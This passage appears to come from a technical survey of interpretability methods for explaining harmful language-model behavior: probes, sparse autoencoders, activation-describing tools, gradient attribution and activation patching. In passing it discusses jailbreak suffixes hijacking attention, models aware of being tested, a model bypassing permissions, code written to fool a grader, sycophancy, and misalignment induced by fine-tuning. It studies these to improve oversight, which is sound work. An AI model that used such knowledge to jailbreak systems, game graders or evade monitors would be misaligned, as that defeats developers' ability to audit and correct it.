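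That explanation may be right, but attention weights must add up to 1, so anything that draws attention to the added string lowers the share left for the request, whether or not that loss makes the model comply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) has stronger evidence for a related explanation because it reports interventions on the model. Blocking the flow of information from the added string to the formatting tokens just before the answer made nearly all successful attacks fail, and copying that flow into failed attacks made them succeed.

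### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Other readings, such as probes, use the activations themselves. A probe is usually a classifier of the form

$$p(\text{property} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability. To build a probe for whether a model has been told that it is taking a test, an investigator collects activations from prompts with and without that information, fits *w* and *b*, and tries the probe on new prompts. The new prompts are essential. If each activation has 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always separate 500 training examples perfectly, even when the labels are random.

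A probe that works on new prompts shows that the property is decodable, meaning that someone can predict it from the activations. This doesn't establish that the model uses the property, as the case of parts of speech in BERT shows. The probe may also have learned something other than the property it is named for. Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious requests were responding to trigger words.

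A probe can only look for a property that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and approximates each activation with a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each direction is an SAE latent, and $f_i$ is how active it is on the current input. The latents come without names, so a language model usually writes a label for each one after seeing text on which it is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labeling as the step where the process becomes less reliable. People judge a label by how well it predicts when the latent is active, and a label that predicts well on one set of texts may fail on another. For example, a latent labeled "deception" might actually respond to crime fiction, and the label would look accurate until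 someone tested it on business emails.

### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It takes activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, produces a description without needing a question. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes its training objective as

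$$J = \mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[1 - \cos(\text{AR}(z), h)\big]$$

The model AV writes a description *z* of the activation *h*, and the model AR rebuilds *h* from *z*. Training makes the rebuilt vector point in nearly the same direction as *h*.

Because a description is scored only on accurate rebuilding, it may score well by giving the topic and style of the text and still leave out whatever led to the answer. Both models also first train on explanations that another language model wrote, which may be one reason the descriptions sound plausible.

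Tests of these tools often check what can be decoded from a model's activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests, among other things, whether descriptions reveal the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English, and compares this with asking the model directly in 32 different ways. Success means that the activations contain information about the writer's native language, but the model might treat the writer the same without it.

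### CHIVE: do readings help to predict what a model will do?

The tests above don't show whether a reading helps anyone explain a behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in August 2026 in *Would this change your answer?*, using a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They reasoned that a good explanation should help someone predict how the model will respond when the prompt changes.

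CHIVE first collects behaviors for which the effects of prompt edits are known. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator flags unexpected behavior. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

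In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were probably responsible.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. They removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not replicate, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

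Another AI model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. One version of this predictor was given only the transcript. The others could also query Gemma's activations up to five times, using an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. They could not change the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

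| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with the transcript, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, when the number of queries and token positions changed, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for the tools.

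The predictors took the tools into account and sometimes benefited. In one case, Gemma explained an odd piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations. The NLA descriptions repeated that phrase and never mentioned the surrounding material, which helped the predictor work out that Gemma had memorized the association. In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, but the NLA described famous streamers, which led the predictor to the wrong conclusion, while the predictor without tools got it right.

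The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never connected the two. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior, a judge found a description of the causal link for only 3 (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. The NLA also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly canceled out.

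Karvonen and colleagues used the same data to test whether models can predict their own behavior better than other models can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own responses. Each model got better at this, but the other model predicted those changes just as well after training on the same examples. In this setting, a model's predictions about itself therefore deserve no more trust than those of another model with the same training.

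### How far the CHIVE result reaches

Earlier studies had found all three tools useful in auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk stands out in the activations. If a model is hiding a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Ordinary behavior usually depends on something already in the prompt, so the auditor has no out-of-place concept to find.

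Developers also use these tools for system cards, the documents in which they report how they tested a new model. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues list several reasons why their result may not carry over:

- Most CHIVE behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes. More sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations.
- System cards often make claims about what a model knew or believed, and detecting such a state can be valuable even if it changes nothing about the behavior.
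- Investigators for a system card can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE.

CHIVE's design may also favor the transcript. Its claims come from edits that an AI investigator thought of while reading prompts and responses, so the collection is unlikely to include a cause that nobody could guess from the text. No one knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the experiments, either.

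Even so, the result matters for system cards, because claims about what a model believes often imply claims about what caused its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The report is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that view, and a description of its activations provides little evidence of that. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention.

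### Using a reading to choose the next experiment

Supporters of these tools often say that their main use is to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this use for explaining a particular behavior. They took four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to a cause and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behavior. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty fine-tuning data. For every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The test may slightly overstate the models' ability, since whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. But the result suggests that investigators rarely lack plausible hypotheses and more often need a way to choose between them.

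A reading can help with that choice if the investigator turns it into a prediction. Suppose an NLA describes the medical model as playing a reckless wellness influencer while it recommends a dose. If that role causes the bad advice, a prompt that firmly establishes a different role should lower the rate of dangerous answers. If the model has instead learned wrong doses, the same edit should make little difference. The investigator should also write down what the transcript alone suggests before using the tool. Karvonen and colleagues found that most case studies in system cards lack this comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

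## What gradients can show

Attention weights and probe scores describe an activation without showing what the rest of the network does with it. A gradient takes the rest of the network into account. It is the rate at which the outcome measure *M* changes when one number inside the model, *a*, changes very slightly:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{M(a+\epsilon) - M(a)}{\epsilon}$$

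Suppose *M* is the logit difference between a dangerous dose and a safe one, and its gradient with respect to one neuron's activation is 0.5. Raising that activation by 0.01 would raise *M* by about 0.005. Backpropagation computes the gradient of *M* with respect to every input and activation in a single backward pass through the network, so an investigator can survey the whole model with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

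A gradient belongs at the intervention level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, but it describes the effect of a tiny intervention. Investigators usually want to know the effect of a large one, such as deleting a sentence from the prompt or removing an attention head's contribution, and that effect can be very different.

### How a zero gradient can hide a large effect

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input:

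$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises with *x* until *x* reaches 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0 because small changes around 2 make no difference, but moving *x* to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing *x*. Researchers call this problem saturation. A prompt that gives a model far more encouragement than it needs to misbehave could produce the same pattern.

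To get around saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x*, and multiplies the average by the distance traveled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the path in the example runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness.

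The attribution depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole path, so the attribution to *x* is 0. With a baseline of −1, where the output is also −1, the attribution is 2. All three answers are right, because each compares *x* = 2 with a different alternative. The usual baselines are a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text, but a vector of zeros doesn't correspond to anything a user could have typed. A matched safe prompt that lines up with the unsafe one token by token is a better baseline, if one is available, because the attributions then add up to the difference in output between the two runs.

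Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Another method, based on Shapley values, a rule for sharing costs or gains among participants, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Resetting either input to 0 would return the output to 0, so the output depends on the second input even though integrated gradients gives it no credit.

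### Randomizing the model

Software often displays attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels or words with the highest scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working down from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after.

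When the model's weights were randomized, maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed the same even when every weight was random, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in one picture remained visible after several rounds of randomization, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which contains the bird. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, if the comparison tracked whether each pixel counted for or against the label.

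Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Their integrated-gradients maps still showed the shape of the object, and an analyst could have taken them for sensible explanations.

Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that the highlighted inputs are the ones that matter. Some of the change in the map when the weights are randomized may also be noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier.

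### Removing the highlighted inputs

A more direct test is to delete the highlighted words and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two scores. If *m*(*x*) is the model's probability for its chosen label on text *x*, and *r* is the set of highlighted words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

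Comprehensiveness measures how far the label's probability falls when the highlighted words are removed, so a high score suggests that the prediction depends on them. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words are kept, so a low score suggests that they are enough for the prediction. Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 95% on the full text, 30% without the highlighted words, and 90% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.05.

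DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in seven datasets by gradient, by attention, at random, and with LIME, a method that perturbs the text many times and fits a simple model to the results. They averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These are the results on three of the datasets, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second:

| Ranking | Movie reviews | FEVER (checking claims) | e-SNLI (comparing sentences) |
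|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

On comprehensiveness, gradients scored higher than both attention and the random ranking in all seven datasets. On sufficiency, they scored slightly worse than random in three. LIME had the best comprehensiveness in six, which is partly expected because it learns from the same kind of edit that the test uses. In five of the seven datasets, attention agreed best with the words people had marked as evidence, so the most plausible ranking was usually not the most faithful one.

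However, a model may become less confident after words are deleted simply because a text with half its words missing is unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the first classifier, rather than because information was missing.

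Their alternative, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in the training and test images, then trains new models from scratch. Removing the pixels that a good ranking puts first should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random at any level of removal, and often did worse. Two methods that combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image did far better than random.

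If two pixels carry the same information, accuracy under ROAR may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR persistently favors blurry maps. The more serious problem for a safety investigation is that retraining produces a different model. ROAR can show that certain inputs are useful for a task, but not which inputs the original model used when it gave a harmful answer. Replacing words with others that keep the prompt natural avoids both the strange inputs and the retraining.

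### An impossibility theorem

The experiments don't settle whether a better method would solve these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, those that are complete and linear, cannot guarantee anything for one common use of attributions. A method is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have on its own. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

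Imagine someone who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the current input, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it." Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of getting the answer right when one or the other description is true, each taken for the least favorable model. The theorem is that

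$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on each, so nobody can be sure of doing better than guessing. The functions below show why. Take an input of 2 and a baseline of 0:

- The saturating function from before rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at *x* = 2.
- The function *x*/2 also rises from 0 to 1, but it is still rising at *x* = 2.
- A function that climbs to 2 at *x* = 1 and then drops back to 1 is falling at *x* = 2.

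In all three cases, the output changes by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives *x* an attribution of 1. That attribution does not indicate which way the output moves near 2.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood in question. It also assumes that the model could have come from a family flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways near the input and to vary as needed elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are that flexible, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

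The theorem concerns worst-case functions that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could identify which features the output responds to, and whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images. These were small networks and local questions, so the results do not give an error rate for language models, but they are evidence that attributions can also fail on trained networks.

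Some uses of gradients remain valid despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. Integrated gradients still account for the total difference in output between an input and its baseline, but that doesn't establish how the model would respond to some other change. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change many times and watching the output. This can require a lot of computation. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

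Correlated inputs also make attribution harder. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. For a prompt, that might mean scoring a threat of deletion as a whole rather than word by word.

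### Attribution patching

The same mathematics applies to components inside the model. Activation patching measures a component's effect exactly, but requires a separate run for each component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion separate neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient in the unsafe run:

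$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{safe}} - a_{\text{unsafe}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

This first-order estimate assumes that the outcome changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose a component has an activation of 2 in the unsafe run and 0 in the safe run, and the outcome depends on it through the saturating function. The estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, but the real patch lowers the outcome by 1. An investigator who trusts the estimate will rule out a component that the behavior depends on.

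Starting from the safe run instead overestimates the effect. The gradient there is 1, so the estimate is (2 − 0) × 1 = 2, twice the true effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) traces one large overestimate to a curve like this one, which starts steep and then levels off. Across the connections it examined, the estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured effects and only weakly related to them (*R*² = 0.27).

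In transformers, saturation is especially common in attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and one has a score 8 higher than the other. Its attention weight is 0.9997, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is about 0.0003. If a patch makes the scores equal, the weight drops by almost 0.5, but the straight-line estimate of the drop is only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues correct this error by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow.

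They also found that cancellation can cause false negatives. For example, a component may directly raise the outcome by 1.00 but lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

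False positives do less damage than false negatives, because an investigator who tests the top candidates with exact patches will discover them. A false negative is not among those candidates, so the same test will miss it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend patching random groups of the components that did not make the list. The results put an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the size of any missed effect.

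### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching results in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion weights. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Someone who tested only the top 20 candidates from attribution patching would have missed it.

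Most of the error comes from curvature, the way the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang estimate this with a second-order term:

$$\Delta \approx \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where δ is the change in the activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The size of the extra term relative to the first estimate also serves as a warning score. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components to do so, and most of the flags were false alarms. For the GPT-2 head, the score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th place.

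The correction usually helps, but in one Pythia task where the activations differed greatly between runs, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. It would not help in the saturation example either, because the function is flat at 2 and has no curvature there. Splitting the path into several steps works better in both cases. Five equal steps from 2 to 0 give an estimate of −0.8, close to the true −1, and five steps reduced the error in the Pythia task to 18%.

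Measuring some components exactly can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a given prompt are in the same direction. They patched a small sample of neurons exactly, took the median error, and shifted the remaining estimates by that amount. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the top candidates exactly.

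Both sets of tests used tasks where one token decides the answer, such as recalling a fact or working out which person in a sentence receives something. It is much less clear how accurate the estimates are for harmful behavior, which often spans whole paragraphs.

### OpenAI's search for latents behind misaligned answers

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI used attribution to search for the causes of misaligned answers. Their earlier method compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the SAE latents whose activity changed most. Those latents may not affect the behavior, and the method requires two closely related models. The new method needs only one model that sometimes behaves badly and sometimes doesn't.

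The model in their main experiment had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each pair consisting of one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. For each answer they estimated what would happen to its log-loss (minus the log of its probability) if a latent's direction returned to its average level at a token of the prompt:

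$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $a_t$ is the activation at token *t*, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-loss. Suppose the activation is 3 units above average along the direction, and the gradient along it is −0.2 for the misaligned answer. The attribution is 0.6, so returning the latent to its average should multiply that answer's probability by about $e^{-0.6}$, or 0.55. If the gradient for the aligned answer is −0.05, the aligned answer's attribution is 0.15, and the difference is 0.45. Averaging these differences over tokens and pairs gives the ranking.

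A latent needs both a gradient and unusual activity to score highly. A latent that could push the model toward a bad answer scores zero if its activity on the prompt was average. Because both answers follow the same prompt, the activations on the prompt are identical, and any difference between the answers' scores comes from the gradients. This rules out differences between prompts as an explanation, but it also means the method can miss a latent that becomes active only after the answer begins.

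Many of the 100 highest-ranked latents, out of roughly 2 million, were obviously related to misalignment. The words closest to their directions included "outrage" for the top latent, "murdering" for the next, and "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral" further down. These labels are suggestive, but they don't show that the latents affect the model's behavior.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore steered with each latent. They subtracted its direction in the misaligned model, added it in a separate aligned model, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of the 100 latents lowered misalignment in the first model or raised it in the second by more than random latents typically did. Latents chosen by attribution also had larger effects on average than those chosen by the older method. The same held in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs of answers and a model that sometimes endorsed users'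 beliefs when it shouldn't.

The same latent ranked first in both experiments. Adding it to the aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent tested. It was named the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political writing and steering with it made the answers aggressive and incendiary. That name fits the evidence better than "misalignment" would, since an inflammatory tone alone might cause a bad grade.

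Steering confirmed many of the top 100 latents but not all of them, so the ranking was useful, but a high rank alone is weak evidence about any one latent. Steering also tests a different change from the one attribution estimates. Steering shows that adding a large amount of a direction to an aligned model can produce bad answers, while attribution estimates how the probabilities of 35 particular answers would have changed if the latent had been at its average level. Checking that estimate would require setting the latent to its average level and recomputing those probabilities.

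The list may also be missing important latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that their estimate is poor on a plateau, as at *x* = 2 in the saturation example, and a latent left off the list for that reason would never have been tested by steering. Without the steering, they could have claimed only that small changes in the top latents affect the odds of a misaligned answer on these prompts. Gradients support this kind of claim about local sensitivity, which was enough to choose which 100 of 2 million latents to test.

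## Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run, which shows the effect of the change directly, whereas gradients only estimate it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for patching, gives a simple example. A model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Overwriting one activation at layer 20 with the activation at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris".

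### The procedure

A full experiment has six steps:

1. Choose a matched pair of unsafe and safe runs. Their inputs should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on both inputs, and store the activations and the outcome measure.
3. Run one of the inputs again. At the chosen component, overwrite the activation with the stored one from the other run, and let the later layers recompute.
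4. Express the change in the outcome measure as a fraction of the gap between the two original runs.
5. Repeat this for every layer, component and token position of interest.
6. Repeat the whole sweep on many pairs of inputs.

The copying can go in either direction. Noising copies a safe-run activation into the unsafe run and tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior. Denoising copies an unsafe-run activation into the safe run and tests whether the component is enough to produce the behavior there. The names come from papers, such as *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that call the run showing the behavior "clean". In safety work the "clean" run is often the harmless one, so it helps to check which direction each paper used before comparing their results.

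If *M* is the outcome measure, the two scores are

$$\text{noising} = \frac{M_{\text{unsafe}} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{unsafe}} - M_{\text{safe}}} \qquad\quad \text{denoising} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{safe}}}{M_{\text{unsafe}} - M_{\text{safe}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap between the runs. Suppose the logit difference between a dangerous dose and a safe one is 3 in the unsafe run and −1 in the safe run, a gap of 4. If noising a head lowers the difference from 3 to 2, the noising score is 1/4. If denoising the same head raises it from −1 to 1, the denoising score is 2/4.

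Scores can fall outside this range, and a small gap can make them meaningless. If a pair of runs differs by only 0.05 and a patch moves the outcome by 0.1, the score is 2. If another pair differs by 4 and the patch moves the outcome by 1, the score is 0.25. The average score is 1.125, which would suggest that the component explains the whole difference, but the total movement is only 27% of the total gap. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated their analysis in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* without the pairs whose gap was below 0.1 logits.

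A patch can also score well by breaking the model. If noising damages the computation so badly that the model favors neither dose, the logit difference falls from 3 to 0 and the score is 0.75. To catch this, *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends looking at the log-probability of each answer separately, which would show that the safe dose had not become much more likely.

Probabilities have a different weakness. They can miss components that push against an answer when that answer is already unlikely. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary", although two of its heads push against that answer. In the run where Zhang and Nanda changed the names, the probability of the original answer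 was already down to 0.03, so a head that pushed against it could lower it by at most 0.03. Probability missed one of the two heads for this reason, but the logit difference revealed both. Similarly, if a safety investigation starts from a safe run where the harmful answer has almost no probability, components that hold the harm back will look irrelevant.

### How the comparison input limits the result

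Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that process which politician is named, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country.

In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with GPT-2 small, the heads that patching detected depended on which names they changed in the prompt. An earlier study had identified three heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching individual heads detected only one of the three. When they changed the names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

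Sometimes no good pair of inputs exists. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that changing an instruction may change the meaning of the whole task. If a behavior appeared after fine-tuning, an investigator can instead copy activations between the original and the fine-tuned model, as Haseeb and Tahir did.

### Why noising and denoising can disagree

Suppose two components, A and B, each have the value 1 in the unsafe run and 0 in the safe run. If they back each other up, the output is the larger of the two values. Noising A leaves B at 1, so the output stays at 1 and the score is 0. Denoising A in the safe run raises the output from 0 to 1, so the score is 1. If the behavior requires both components, the output is the smaller of the two values, and the results reverse:

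| Output | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B (either is enough) | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller of A and B (both required) | 1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An investigator who used only noising would conclude that neither backup component matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that noising recovers every component of an "and" arrangement but not of an "or" arrangement, that denoising does the opposite, and that both recover components whose effects add up. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, according to the paper. For harmful behavior, missing components of an "or" arrangement is more worrying than missing components of an "and" arrangement, because a developer who disables one route to the behavior needs to know whether another is available.

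In the example, noising A and B together would reveal the backup, because the output would fall to 0. In a real model, the investigator has to guess which components to combine. Interaction effects, covered in the next section, measure how much the result for one component depends on the others.

Backup in real models is usually partial. Some heads have little effect until another head is disrupted, and then they replace part of its effect. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one study found that backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would seem to add only 0.6.

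Denoising can also mislead. As with the neuron in the "Nobel" and "Peace" network, restoring a late component can bring the behavior back even if the computation that matters happened many layers earlier.

### Replacing an activation with zero, an average or another input's value

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resampled ablation uses its activation on some other input. If that other input is the matched safe one, resampled ablation is the same as noising.

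These choices can give very different results for the same head. Suppose a head adds 6 to the logit difference in the unsafe run, 5 in the safe run, and 5 on average over ordinary text. If the effects add up, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 6, while mean ablation and noising lower it by 1. Most of what the head adds is constant, and later layers may rely on that constant for reasons unrelated to the dose. Noising measures how much the head contributes to the difference between the two runs. Zero ablation also removes the constant part, so it measures the model's total dependence on the head.

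*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that, in a simple model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two runs, while the effect of removing it depends on the activation itself. Without further assumptions, neither effect limits the size of the other. The paper constructs cases with any number of redundant components in which patching any one of them flips the output but removing any one does not.

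A component may never output zero in normal use. It may rarely output its average either, as with a head that outputs 0 or 10 but hardly ever anything near 5. Substituting either value may therefore change the outcome just because later layers receive unfamiliar input, as can happen when words are deleted from a prompt. Checking ordinary performance helps here. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) set individual heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero. This raised accuracy by up to 44% on prompts designed to mislead the model and lowered it by at most 6% on plain prompts, so the heads' effect was fairly specific to the misleading prompts.

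The same paper also copied head outputs from the plain runs into the misleading ones. Patching the four most influential heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers, which agree with a wrong opinion, from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the sample contained only sycophantic answers, so any disturbance could only lower it. The drop is therefore most informative when compared with the effect of patching other heads.

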